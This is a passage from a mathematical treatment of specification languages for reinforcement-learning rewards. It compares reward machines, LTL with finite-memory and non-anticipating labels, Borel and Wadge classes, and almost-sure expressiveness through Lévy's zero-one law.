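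We can add the label "carrying", which is true when the reward machine for this task is in its carrying state. A Markov reward of 1 when "carrying" and "office" are both true, and 0 otherwise, then expresses the requirement. As with "loaded", the label now stores the memory that the reward machine would otherwise store. The automaton for "carrying" needs the same three states as the machine, since it has to record whether the agent visited the office too early.

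### Where finite memory runs out

BALANCED RETURNS, which compares the number of tools borrowed with the number returned whenever a bell rings, still cannot be expressed. Suppose a Büchi automaton with N states over "borrow", "return" and "bell" expresses it. In one acceptable trace, the agent borrows N tools one by one and returns all N, the bell rings once, and nothing happens afterwards. The automaton therefore has an accepting run on this trace.

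During the N borrowing steps, the run passes through N + 1 states, counting the one before the first step. Two of these must be the same state, so the steps between them form a loop of some length k ≥ 1. Let the run go around the loop one extra time. This gives a run on a trace with N + k borrowings, N returns and then the bell. Its ending is unchanged, so it still visits accepting states infinitely often, and the automaton accepts. But k tools are missing when the bell rings. No Büchi automaton therefore expresses BALANCED RETURNS, and by the composition argument neither does LTL with finite-memory labels. (The more usual version of this argument cuts the loop out instead of repeating it. That would leave more returns than borrowings, which may be physically impossible.)

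Reward machines have the same problem. A machine with N states is in the same state after i borrowings as after j, for some i < j. If the agent then returns i tools and the bell rings, the machine gives the same reward in both cases, although the counts match only in the first. So no reward machine, even with finite-memory labels, gives a reward of 1 whenever the bell rings with matching counts and 0 otherwise.

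The argument holds only if the supply of tools is unlimited. If the shed holds ten tools, an automaton with eleven states can track how many are out, so "balanced" is a finite-memory label. *CEDAR* (2026), which represents an agent's skills as finite automata, relies on limits of this kind. It uses labels such as has_3_cobblestone instead of a running total, and assumes each subtask ends within a bounded number of events.

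Several groups have built reward machines with unlimited memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a finite automaton and lets the automaton check whether each counter is zero. One counter is enough for BALANCED RETURNS. The machine adds 1 for each borrowing, subtracts 1 for each return, and checks for zero when the bell rings. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack instead. In one task, an agent walks through a maze to a treasure and has to go back by exactly the same path. The machine puts each move on the stack and removes them in reverse order. A single stack can do more than a single counter, but two counters can simulate any computer program.

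The extra memory makes learning harder because a policy may need to take it into account. Varricchione and colleagues show that the number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so they also consider policies that see only the top few symbols on the stack. In the maze, the top symbol is enough to choose the right move.

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, take a third approach. The Runtime Monitoring Language describes sequences of events and can store values in variables. After each event, a monitor rewrites the description to say what must come next, and the agent sees the current version along with the environment's state. A single description can express "A happens N times, then B happens N times" for every N. The monitor may then have infinitely many states, and if so, the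 standard convergence guarantees for learning with a table of values do not apply. The language's exact expressive power is an open question.

Their experiments do not test this unlimited memory. In the main one, the agent reads a number N from a square marked A, visits B and C, and then has to observe D exactly N times. N ranged from 1 to 10, so a large enough ordinary reward machine could specify the task. Agents trained with the new machines learned it for every N tested, while the counting automata failed for N above 3. But the counting automata failed because the designers had given them no input symbols for larger numbers, rather than because they lacked memory. The experiment is therefore better evidence that events carrying numbers are convenient.

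A second example can be read the same way. After N observations of A and one of B, the agent must go to C if N is less than a constant M, and to D otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues count M branches for ordinary reward machines and counting automata, but a constant number for their own formalism. With a finite-memory label "at least M so far", an ordinary reward machine also needs only a constant number of states, because the automaton that computes the label contains the M cases.

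When labels are computed with finite memory, machines with counters or stacks are still strictly more expressive than ordinary reward machines. A label that could count without limit would remove this difference too, and a program that reads the prefix can compute such a label.

### Checker circuits

One reason to limit labels to finite memory, rather than allow each one a counter or a stack, is that any number of finite-memory labels running side by side still use only finite memory. Labels with one stack each do not have this property. Suppose the agent first borrows tools, then returns them, then repairs them. One label could check that there were as many returns as borrowings, and another that there were as many repairs as returns. Together they check that all three numbers are equal, which a machine with a single stack cannot do.

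More seriously, the trick with the label "ok" still works for a great many requirements. For ORDERED DELIVERY, a three-state automaton can make the label "done" true at the first office visit if the agent already has coffee. The specification then needs only the formula F done.

Hardware engineers routinely do much the same thing. They write an assertion about a chip in a specification language, and a tool turns it into a checker, a small circuit that monitors the chip's signals and has one output, "bad". The property left to verify is always G ¬bad. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to software. Its system translates C programs into circuits whose output indicates whether the program has reached an error, then runs existing hardware verification tools on the result. To check that a program terminates, the system transforms the circuit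 so that the output instead signals a return to an earlier state, which would mean that the program can loop forever. In a comparison with five established software verifiers on more than 16,000 benchmark tasks, the system solved the second-highest number of tasks in both the error and termination categories.

Engineers do not regard G ¬bad as an empty specification, because anyone can inspect the checker and see how large it is. *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes leaving such checkers in the finished chip to detect malicious changes. The method is to synthesise the design with and without the checkers and compare the maximum clock frequency, power consumption and chip area. The differences measure how computing the label affects the chip. No such measurement is possible for BALANCED RETURNS with an unlimited supply of tools,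 because no finite circuit computes "bad".

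## Labels that depend only on the past

A storekeeper with enough paper can check BALANCED RETURNS for any number of tools, because the answer at each bell depends only on what has already happened. This suggests a weaker restriction: a label may use any amount of memory but may not depend on the future. A label is non-anticipating if its value at step t depends only on the prefix up to step t, so that any two traces that agree up to step t have the same label value at step t.

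Every finite-memory label is non-anticipating. So is "balanced", even though it can need unlimited memory. The label "this is the agent's last visit to the dock" is not, because its value depends on whether the agent ever comes back. A non-anticipating label may depend on the prefix in a way that no program could compute.

Probability theorists call this property adaptedness. A random process X₀, X₁, X₂, … is adapted if the information available at time t determines Xₜ. A gambler's winnings after t rounds are adapted, but the most the gambler will ever win is not, because it depends on future rounds. This section assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, so the adapted labels are exactly the non-anticipating ones when the information at time t is the prefix up to step t. The first step at which such a label is true is a stopping time, meaning an observer can tell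 when it has come.

A non-anticipating label is determined by the set of finite prefixes at whose last step it is true, and any set of finite prefixes defines such a label. A language over these labels therefore builds requirements on infinite traces from facts about finite prefixes. The Borel hierarchy measures how complicated that construction has to be.

### Open sets, closed sets and the levels above them

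The hierarchy starts from a distance between sequences. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, define the distance between two different sequences as 2⁻ʲ, where j is the first position at which they differ, so sequences are close if they agree for a long time.

A requirement is open if every acceptable trace has a prefix whose continuations are all acceptable. ORDERED DELIVERY is open, since nothing the agent does after the delivery can undo it. A requirement is closed if every unacceptable trace has a prefix whose continuations are all unacceptable. BALANCED RETURNS and HIDDEN LEAK are closed. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains closed requirements using an imaginary "ghost monitor", which reads a trace step by step and tracks which verdicts are still possible. If the requirement is closed,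 the monitor can reject every unacceptable trace after finitely many steps.

ENDLESS DOCKING is neither open nor closed. But "the agent docks at least n times" is open for each n, and ENDLESS DOCKING is the intersection of all these requirements. The higher levels come from such infinite lists:

- Σ₁ contains the open sets and Π₁ the closed sets.
- Σ₂ contains the unions of infinite lists of closed sets, and Π₂ the intersections of infinite lists of open sets.
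- Σ₃ contains the unions of infinite lists of Π₂ sets, and Π₃ the intersections of infinite lists of Σ₂ sets.

A union corresponds to "there is" and an intersection to "for every", so the subscript counts alternations between the two. ENDLESS DOCKING is in Π₂ because it requires that for every n there is a step by which the agent has docked n times. Each class contains both classes of the level below. By a standard theorem, all six classes are different if the agent always has at least two actions.

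### Four ways to use a set of prefixes

Manna and Pnueli start with a set Φ of finite prefixes and define four operators that turn it into a set of infinite traces. Let p be the label that is true whenever the prefix so far is in Φ. Each operator then corresponds to a short formula:

| Operator | Which prefixes must be in Φ | Formula | Manna and Pnueli's name | Borel class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
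| A | all | G p | safety | Π₁ | BALANCED RETURNS |
| E | at least one | F p | guarantee | Σ₁ | ORDERED DELIVERY |
| R | infinitely many | GF p | recurrence | Π₂ | ENDLESS DOCKING |
| P | all but finitely many | FG p | persistence | Σ₂ | The agent eventually stops docking for good |

Manna and Pnueli proved that each operator produces exactly the sets in its Borel class. With the right non-anticipating label, the formula G p can therefore express any closed requirement, and each of the other three formulas can express any requirement in its class.

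To see why, we define a label p for each requirement R. If R is closed, let p be true as long as some continuation of the prefix so far is in R. Then p is always true on a trace in R, and on any other trace it becomes false at the first prefix that has no continuation in R. If R is open, let p be true once every continuation of the prefix is in R.

If R is in Π₂, it is the intersection of open sets O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on. We can assume that each set contains the next, since replacing each Oₙ by O₁ ∩ … ∩ Oₙ leaves the intersection unchanged. After t steps, let the score be the largest n ≤ t such that every continuation of the prefix is in Oₙ, or 0 if there is none. The score never goes down. On a trace in R it grows without limit, because for every n the trace has a prefix whose continuations are all in Oₙ. On a trace outside some Oₙ it stays below n. Let p be true at a step if and only if the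 score goes up there. Then GF p holds for exactly the traces in R. *Finite-memory strategies in two-player infinite games* (2021) gives a similar proof, with colours 0 and 1 on the prefixes instead of a label.

If R is in Σ₂, its complement is in Π₂, so some formula GF p expresses the complement. FG ¬p then expresses R.

One informal requirement can lead to formulas in different classes. Adapting Manna and Pnueli's examples, suppose that a system should reply to a bell:

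- "If the bell rings at the first step, a reply follows" is a guarantee requirement.
- "Every bell is followed by a reply" is a recurrence requirement. It has the form GF p, where p is true when no bell is waiting for a reply.
- "If the bell rings infinitely often, there are infinitely many replies" is neither recurrence nor persistence, but is a Boolean combination of recurrence requirements, GF bell → GF reply.

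The last version lets the system ignore any finite number of bells. Manna and Pnueli warn against reading it too literally, since no implementation can delay replying until it has determined whether there will be infinitely many bells.

### The differences that remain

The formulas F ok, G ok and GF ok are interchangeable if labels can depend on the future. They are no longer interchangeable if labels can depend only on the past, for example when the agent can dock or stay away at every step.

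ENDLESS DOCKING cannot have the form F p. If it did, p would be true at some step t of a trace where the agent docks at every step. Consider a second trace that is identical through step t, but where the agent never docks again. Since p is non-anticipating, it is also true at step t of the second trace, so F p accepts a trace that violates ENDLESS DOCKING.

G p cannot express the requirement of infinitely many visits, for the same reason that a discounted reward with an "at least" threshold cannot. Both can reject a trace only at some finite prefix, and no finite prefix rules out infinitely many visits.

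We construct a counterexample to FG p from the label's own values. The agent stays away until p is false, which must happen because FG p would have to fail if the agent stayed away forever. The agent then docks once and stays away again until p is next false, which must happen for the same reason. Repeating this gives a trace where the agent docks infinitely often but p is false infinitely often, so FG p rejects an acceptable trace.

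The formula GF dock expresses ENDLESS DOCKING. A language that has GF but not FG therefore differs from one that has FG but not GF, whatever non-anticipating labels the designer invents.

But the restriction prevents very little for many practical requirements. Of the 55 common LTL patterns in Spot's documentation, 37 have safety as their most precise class, 12 have recurrence, and six have other classes. The trick with the label "ok" still works almost unchanged for all 37 safety patterns. The designer can define a label p that means "not yet violated", and the specification is always G p.

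Arbitrary non-anticipating labels also create a difference that does not appear with finite-memory labels. Manna and Pnueli state that a requirement is both recurrence and persistence exactly when it is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee requirements. This is true of requirements that a finite automaton can define, but not in general. For a counterexample, suppose the bell first rings after n silent steps and turns on a green light. Each of the next n visits to the dock then switches the light between green and red, and later visits have no effect. The requirement is that the bell rings and the light ends up green.

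Let p be true when the bell has rung and the light is green. The light changes only finitely often, so GF p and FG p both express the requirement. Suppose some Boolean combination of F p₁, …, F pₖ also expresses it. (Such combinations also cover safety requirements, since G p is the negation of F ¬p.) Consider a trace where the bell first rings after k + 1 silent steps.

If the agent never docks after that, the light stays green and the trace is acceptable. By some step, all the formulas F pᵢ that are true of this trace have become true. If the agent instead docks once after that step and then never again, the light turns red, so the combination has to change its value. The formulas that were already true stay true, so at least one more must become true. Repeating this k + 1 times would require at least k + 1 formulas, but there are only k.

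### What LTL and automata can express

LTL with finitely many non-anticipating labels expresses exactly the Boolean combinations of recurrence requirements. Büchi automata over such labels express the same requirements.

For one direction, LTL can express every Boolean combination of recurrence requirements, because each requirement has the form GF p and LTL includes "not", "and" and "or". Büchi automata can express these combinations too, since every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton.

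For the other direction, the Muller construction used for finite-memory labels also works here, because it doesn't depend on how much memory the labels need. The given formula or Büchi automaton has an equivalent deterministic Muller automaton. The Muller automaton's state after step t depends only on the labels up to step t, and these depend only on the prefix, so for each state q the label "at q" is non-anticipating. Acceptance is a Boolean combination of the formulas GF (at q), each of which is a recurrence requirement.

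In *On the Borel complexity of MSO definable sets of branches*, Bojańczyk et al. prove a related result for a richer logic that describes the whole tree of possible prefixes and allows arbitrary extra predicates on them.

The difference between LTL and omega-automata therefore disappears again. Adding counters or a stack to an automaton also gives no advantage, provided the automaton is deterministic and accepts according to which of its finitely many control states it visits infinitely often. The same proof applies because the control state at each step depends only on the prefix.

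Deterministic Büchi automata remain weaker than nondeterministic ones. A deterministic one corresponds to a formula GF acc, so it can express only recurrence requirements. A nondeterministic one can also express FG p, by guessing the step from which p will always be true.

The number of times a formula uses GF and FG matters too. Manna and Pnueli show that every LTL formula is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses GF pᵢ ∨ FG qᵢ, where each pᵢ and qᵢ refers only to the past. Some of these clauses can be merged with a suitable label. For example, GF p ∧ GF q is equivalent to GF r, where r is true at a q step if p was true at some earlier step and q was not true between the two steps. Both may be true at the earlier step. But for every n, some conjunctions of n + 1 clauses have no equivalent with n clauses, even with arbitrary non-anticipating labels. A language that limits the number of clauses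 is therefore strictly weaker than full LTL.

The theorem also depends on having finitely many labels. Skrzypczak (2013), in *Topological extension of parity automata*, attaches a natural number to every prefix so that on each trace some number occurs infinitely often. A trace is acceptable if the smallest such number is even. If the numbers have an upper bound, the resulting requirement is a Boolean combination of recurrence requirements. Skrzypczak proves that, without a bound, such schemes define exactly the sets in both Σ₃ and Π₃. *Infinite lexicographic products of positional objectives* (2025) constructs requirements in this larger class that are not finite Boolean combinations of recurrence requirements.

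### Labelling as a game

We can describe the choice of labels as a game between two players. At each turn, player 1 adds a step to a trace and player 2 chooses which labels are true there. Player 2 wins if the resulting word satisfies a given formula exactly when the trace meets a given requirement. Player 2 must label each step before seeing the next, so a strategy for player 2 is a non-anticipating labelling, and a winning strategy is one under which the formula expresses the requirement.

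The proof that F p cannot express ENDLESS DOCKING amounts to a winning strategy for player 1. Player 1 docks at every step until player 2 writes that p is true, and then never docks again.

This is a version of a game that the logician William Wadge introduced to compare sets of infinite sequences. A set A is Wadge reducible to a set B if some continuous function f satisfies

x ∈ A exactly when f(x) ∈ B

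for every sequence x. A function from sequences to sequences is continuous if a finite prefix of x always determines any given letter of f(x). *Topological Complexity of Context-Free omega-Languages* (2008) explains the idea as A being less complicated than B, because to check whether x is in A we only have to check whether f(x) is in B. In Wadge's own game, player 2 may skip turns, as long as the output is still infinite. *Bad Wadge-like reducibilities on the Baire space* (2012) covers the version without skipping, where player 2 has a winning strategy exactly when some reduction never increases distances. With the distance used here, such a function is one whose letter at step t depends only on the input up to step t.

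A non-anticipating labelling is a continuous function from traces to words. A formula expresses a requirement under such a labelling exactly when the labelling reduces the requirement to the set of words that satisfy the formula. Comparing specification languages up to non-anticipating labels therefore comes down to Wadge reducibility.

If A reduces to B, then A belongs to every Borel class that B belongs to. The reduction is a continuous function f, and A is the set of x with f(x) in B. If B is open, then whenever f(x) is in B, some finite prefix of f(x) guarantees this. A finite prefix of x determines that prefix of f(x), so A is open too. The same holds for closed sets and for all the classes built from open and closed sets.

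A set is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every member of the class reduces to it, so it is as complicated as any member. For example, the set of words where p is true infinitely often is complete for Π₂, because every Π₂ requirement can be written as GF p under some non-anticipating labelling.

### AVERAGE UPTIME is out of reach

Let Wⱼ be the number of working steps among the first j. AVERAGE UPTIME says that

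for every m ≥ 1 there is an i ≥ 1 such that for every j ≥ i, Wⱼ/j ≥ 1/2 − 1/m.

For fixed m, i and j, the first j steps determine whether the inequality holds, so the three alternating quantifiers put the requirement in Π₃. For a fixed m, the requirement is the persistence property FG pₘ, where pₘ is true when the running fraction is at least 1/2 − 1/m. But AVERAGE UPTIME requires FG pₘ for every m, and an LTL formula can combine only finitely many of these properties.

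This does not yet rule out a cleverer formula, but we can do so by showing that AVERAGE UPTIME is complete for Π₃ if the agent can work or rest at every step. Any Π₃ requirement R is an intersection of Σ₂ requirements, so there are labels q₀, q₁, q₂, … such that a trace is in R exactly when each label is false only finitely often. At step t, let cₜ be the smallest m ≤ t for which qₘ is false, or t + 1 if there is none.

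If the trace is in R, every number occurs only finitely often in the sequence c₀, c₁, c₂, … . If the trace is not in R, some qₘ is false infinitely often. Whenever qₘ is false at a step t ≥ m, cₜ is at most m, so some number up to m occurs infinitely often.

Player 2 now has to turn these numbers into a schedule of working and resting, with one dip for each number c in turn. Each dip starts when the agent has worked and rested for equal numbers of steps. The agent then rests until the running fraction of working steps is at or below 1/2 − 1/(c + 3), and works until it is back at exactly 1/2. The last resting step may take the fraction slightly below the target, but this error approaches zero as the schedule gets longer. Each dip takes at least two steps, so player 2 always has the next number in time.

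If every number occurs only finitely often, the dips get steadily shallower, and the lower limit of the running fraction is 1/2. If some number c occurs infinitely often, the fraction keeps dropping to 1/2 − 1/(c + 3) or below, and the schedule fails the requirement. So R reduces to AVERAGE UPTIME. Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove (2024) use the same condition, that every number occurs only finitely often, in *A positional Π⁰₃-complete objective* to prove completeness for a game in which a running total must tend to infinity.

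Every recurrence requirement is in both Σ₃ and Π₃, and so is every Boolean combination of them. If AVERAGE UPTIME were such a combination, it would be in Σ₃. Every Π₃ requirement reduces to it, so all of those would be in Σ₃ as well. But the two classes are different. Therefore no LTL formula expresses AVERAGE UPTIME, even with non-anticipating labels that use unlimited memory and that no program could compute. (Whether a formula can agree with it on all traces except a set of probability zero is another matter.)

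This result depends on the exact wording. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, give the Borel classes of several requirements on long-run averages, and some of them are only on the second level. The four possible versions for working steps are:

| Requirement on the running fraction | Borel class | Formula with one non-anticipating label |
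|---|---|---|
| Lower limit at least 1/2 | Π₃ | none |
| Lower limit above 1/2 | Σ₂ | FG p |
| Upper limit at least 1/2 | Π₂ | GF p |
| Upper limit above 1/2 | Σ₃ | none |

(The last row follows from the first by exchanging work and rest and taking the complement.)

The requirement "lower limit above 1/2" can be written as FG p, using a counter m that starts at 1. Whenever the running fraction is below 1/2 + 1/m, p is false at that step and m increases by 1. At all other steps, p is true. If the lower limit is above 1/2, m eventually becomes large enough that the fraction never falls below 1/2 + 1/m again, and p stays true. If the lower limit is 1/2 or less, the fraction falls below 1/2 + 1/m however large m gets, so p is false infinitely often. Changing "at least" to "above" therefore makes the requirement expressible as a very simple formula.

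The average itself is fairly simple. Boker and colleagues extend Manna and Pnueli's classes to functions that give each trace a value. Their counterpart of persistence is the class of functions that take the lower limit of values attached to prefixes, and the long-run fraction of working steps is one of these. We get a requirement on the third level only when we compare this fraction with a threshold using "at least".

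### Looking ahead a finite distance

Non-anticipation may seem too strict, since a label known one step late is hardly more suspicious than one known immediately. Holtmann, Kaiser and Thomas (2012), in *Degrees of Lookahead in Regular Infinite Games*, distinguish several degrees of look-ahead. In our terms, the labels at step i may depend on the trace up to step i, up to step i + d for some fixed d, or up to step h(i) for some increasing function h. In the most general case, the labels at each step depend on a finite prefix of the trace, whose length can vary between traces.

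LTL cannot express any further requirements even in the most general case. The labelling is still a continuous function, so by the argument about reductions, every requirement LTL expresses with such labels is a Boolean combination of recurrence requirements.

But the argument that made all languages equal used only a label's value at the first step. Suppose such a label, "ok", can depend on any number of future steps, as long as some finite prefix of every trace determines its value at the first step. Then there is a single bound N such that the first N steps of any trace determine that value.

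To see this, suppose there is no such bound. Then there are arbitrarily long prefixes after which the value is still open. Only finitely many first steps are possible, so at least one of them begins arbitrarily long prefixes of this kind. The same is true of some second step after it, and so on. Continuing in this way gives an infinite trace on which the value never settles, contrary to the assumption. (This is König's lemma, which Holtmann and colleagues also use.)

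With finite look-ahead, the formula "ok" therefore expresses only bounded-horizon requirements, where the first N steps determine whether the requirement holds. These are exactly the requirements that are both safety and guarantee. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, note that these requirements correspond to the formulas whose only temporal operator is X. None of the 55 patterns that Spot classifies is a bounded-horizon requirement.

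The bound depends on having only finitely many possible steps. If the first state could display any natural number n, the label "the agent docks at step n" would still settle on every trace, but no single bound would work for all traces.

The bound also relies on including every trace. Suppose a bell rings with probability 1/2 at each step, and "ok" says whether the agent docks immediately after the first ring. This label settles on every trace where the bell rings, though there is no limit on how long that takes, and never settles on a trace where the bell never rings. Holtmann and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which removing one infinite sequence from the set of possible inputs eliminates the bound.

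## Labels that predict, and agreement with probability one

No LTL formula over non-anticipating labels agrees with AVERAGE UPTIME on every trace, but an engineer may accept a formula that agrees with it almost surely. Two specifications agree almost surely if the set of traces on which they differ has probability zero, where the environment and policy together determine the probabilities. For example, the single trace in which a fair coin lands heads forever has probability zero. By this standard, the formula FG p with one non-anticipating label can express any requirement that can be assigned a probability.

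### Lévy's zero-one law

For a fixed environment and policy, a requirement R has some conditional probability after each step, given the prefix so far. By Lévy's zero-one law, with probability one, this probability tends to 1 if the trace is in R and to 0 if it is not. *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* (Shafer, Vovk and Takemura, 2009) translates Lévy's own statement, which requires only that R be measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined probability. Every set in the Borel hierarchy is measurable, so the law covers all six running examples except SECRECY.

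For our purposes it is enough that the conditional probability ends up on the correct side of 1/2, and this has a short proof.

1. For any ε > 0, some requirement C that depends only on the first n steps, for some n, is a close approximation to R. That is, the set D of traces that are in exactly one of R and C has probability below ε. (This is a standard fact about measurable sets.)
2. From step n on, the prefix determines whether the trace is in C. The conditional probability of R is then within the conditional probability of D of 1 if the trace is in C, and of 0 if it is not.
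3. Consider the prefixes at which the conditional probability of D first reaches 1/2. No trace has two of them, and after each one, D has a chance of at least 1/2. So the probability of ever reaching such a prefix is at most twice the probability of D, which is less than 2ε.
4. Leave out the traces in D and the traces with such a prefix, which together have probability below 3ε. On all other traces, the conditional probability of R is on the correct side of 1/2 from step n on. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability of being on the wrong side infinitely often is zero.

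Using thresholds below 1/2 in step 3 gives the full law. Step 3 also adds up the probabilities of infinitely many prefixes. Standard probability theory allows this, but some accounts of rational belief allow only finite sums. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) examines how much of the law still holds when only finite sums are allowed.

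Now let the label `likely` be true at a step if R has conditional probability at least 1/2 given the prefix up to that step. This label depends only on the steps so far. With probability one, it is true from some step on if the trace is in R, and false from some step on otherwise. The formulas `FG likely` and `GF likely` therefore both agree with R almost surely, so a language whose only formulas are `FG p` again ties with all of LTL. A one-state reward machine that gives reward 1 whenever `likely` is true also ties with them if we judge it by its long-run average reward, which is almost surely 1 or 0.

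The formulas F p and G p are still weaker. Suppose a device works with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of the other steps, and divide the steps into blocks of length 2, 3, 4 and so on. The requirement is that the device works at least once in every block, which has probability (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)… ≈ 0.58. If F p agreed with this requirement almost surely, p would have to be true after some prefix. Every continuation of that prefix would satisfy F p, but with positive probability the device fails throughout some later block and violates the requirement. The opposite requirement, that the device fails throughout at least one block, rules out G p in the same way.

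### A device of unknown quality

Suppose a device is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The better kind works at each step with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, independently of the other steps. The trace shows only whether the device works at each step. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of steps at which the device works tends to 0.6 for the better kind and 0.4 for the other. So, with probability one, the device meets AVERAGE UPTIME if and only if it is of the better kind.

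Each working step multiplies the odds of the better kind by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failed step divides them by 1.5. After 12 working and 8 failed steps, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5.06 to 1, a probability of about 0.835. The odds depend only on the device's lead, which is the number of working steps minus the number of failed ones, so "likely" is true exactly when the lead is at least 0.

The lead of a better device grows by 0.2 per step on average, so it eventually stays positive, while the lead of a worse device eventually stays negative. FG therefore likely gives the right answer with probability one. G likely would not, because a better device has a two-in-three chance of falling behind at some point. F would likely accept 80% of the traces of worse devices.

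FG likely is still wrong on some traces. If the device fails, works, fails, works and so on forever, the running fraction tends to 1/2, which meets the requirement. But the lead alternates between −1 and 0, so "likely" is false at every other step. This trace has probability zero for both kinds of device and is extremely regular, as one might expect of an exception. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) shows that, for a computable distribution, the traces on which the conditional probabilities converge to the truth are the ones that count as random in standard senses from the theory of computation. But a device on a timer often produces regular traces, so ignoring them is safe only if the assumed distribution is right.

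### What the designer has to know

The label in this example was designed for devices with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. If a device works with probability exactly 1/2, AVERAGE UPTIME still holds almost surely, but the lead is a symmetric random walk. Bouyer, Brihaye and colleagues (2020), in *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models*, recall that a walk with at most a 1/2 chance of stepping up comes down to zero with probability one. By symmetry, this walk also comes back up to zero from below. It therefore keeps crossing zero, so the lead is −1 infinitely often and FG likely is almost surely wrong.

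The label also depends on the policy. Under a policy that docks with probability 1/2 at each step, ENDLESS DOCKING has probability 1 after every prefix, so "likely" is always true. If the agent switches to a policy that never docks, the formula FG "likely" still accepts the trace. An agent that learned from this label would have no reason to dock.

Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, considers using the probability of a requirement to monitor a running system, but rejects the idea because the probability is defined only if the system comes from a known distribution over systems, which is a poor assumption for systems that people design.

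Verification tools often have the information, because their input is a complete Markov chain. A Markov decision process becomes such a chain once a policy that depends only on the current state is fixed. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, add an operator to LTL for "at least a fraction p of the time", defined by a lower limit as in AVERAGE UPTIME. A run of a finite chain almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves, and visits every state in it infinitely often. Their algorithm computes the long-run fraction for each such set and creates a new label that is true in the sets where the fraction is high enough. It then replaces the frequency operator with F applied to this label. So in a known finite chain, AVERAGE UPTIME becomes F p, where p is an ordinary label on single states. When the policy is not fixed, Forejt and Krčál can handle only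 a fragment of the logic, and even simple formulas may require a policy with infinite memory.

Restricting labels to single states therefore does not prevent this collapse. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020) points out that if changing finitely many steps of a trace never affects whether it meets a requirement, then in a Markov chain the probability of meeting that requirement, given the steps so far, depends only on the current state. "Likely" is then itself a label on single states for such requirements, including ENDLESS DOCKING and AVERAGE UPTIME.

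### One label for many policies

A designer who does not know the policy can still find one label that works for any infinite list of policies. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the distributions of traces under these policies, and mix them:

Q = ½P₁ + ¼P₂ + ⅛P₃ + …

This is the distribution of a trace if we pick a policy at random with these weights and run it. If we compute "likely" from Q, then by Lévy's law FG likely and R differ only on a set N with Q(N) = 0. Since Q(N) is at least 2⁻ⁿPₙ(N), Pₙ(N) = 0 for every n, so FG likely and R agree almost surely under every policy on the list. The same argument works for a list of environments.

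Such a list can include every policy that a computer program can carry out, because every program is a finite string and we can list all finite strings. This covers programs that flip coins and neural networks whose weights have finite precision. For each requirement, a single non-anticipating label therefore works for every policy that a computer can run.

One label can even cover a family too large to list. Fischer describes a monitor for LTL requirements that works on any finite Markov chain without knowing its probabilities. The monitor records which states and transitions have occurred and finds the set of states the run is currently circulating among. Its verdict is the one that would be correct with probability one if the run stayed in that set forever. For ENDLESS DOCKING, the verdict is true if the set includes the dock. Almost surely, the set eventually stops changing and the verdict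 is correct from then on, so FG verdict agrees with the requirement for every finite chain. A traditional monitor gives a verdict only when the prefix determines whether the requirement holds, and Fischer cites a count in which this never happens for 43 of 97 common patterns.

### Every working probability at once

Suppose a device works with the same unknown probability θ at each step, independently of the other steps, and θ can be any number from 0 to 1. There are too many possible values to list. But let the label "ahead" be true when the average so far is at least 1/2. Then GF ahead agrees almost surely with AVERAGE UPTIME for every θ:

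- If θ > 1/2, the average tends to θ, so "ahead" is true from some step on, and the requirement holds.
- If θ < 1/2, "ahead" is false from some step on, and the requirement fails.
- If θ = 1/2, the average tends to 1/2, so the requirement holds. The lead returns to zero infinitely often, so "ahead" is true infinitely often.

FG ahead fails only at θ = 1/2, and adding some tolerance fixes this. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) describes an interval around the running average that the information theorist Thomas Cover introduced. The interval shrinks to a point, but slowly enough that it almost surely contains θ from some step on. If "possible" is true when the interval contains a number that is at least 1/2, then FG possible also works for every θ.

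There are other requirements for which FG and GF differ again. Suppose the running fraction must tend to a rational number. List the rational numbers, and at each step let the candidate be the first one on the list that lies in Cover's interval. If θ is rational, the candidate almost surely settles on θ. If θ is irrational, every rational number eventually drops out of the interval, so the candidate changes infinitely often. Let "steady" be true when the candidate is the same as at the previous step. FG steady then agrees with the requirement for every θ. (Cover's own test also has to settle on the answer "irrational", and it can fail for a set of irrational values with total length zero.)

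No formula GF r does the same. If one did, we could guess at each step that θ is rational if r was last true more recently than "steady" was last false, and irrational otherwise. For rational θ, "steady" is eventually never false again while r keeps becoming true. For irrational θ, r is eventually never true again while "steady" keeps becoming false. The guess would therefore be right from some step on, whatever θ is. But Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) show in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* that no sequence of tests can reliably distinguish rational from irrational values of θ, even in the limit, because this would require both hypotheses to be countable unions of closed sets, and the set of irrational numbers is not one.

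This is the class Σ₂ again, but its members are now sets of distributions instead of sets of traces. Genin and Kelly (2017) develop the general parallel in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*. They give a theorem about what an observer can verify in the limit on every sequence, and a statistical counterpart for unknown distributions.

### Every action sequence

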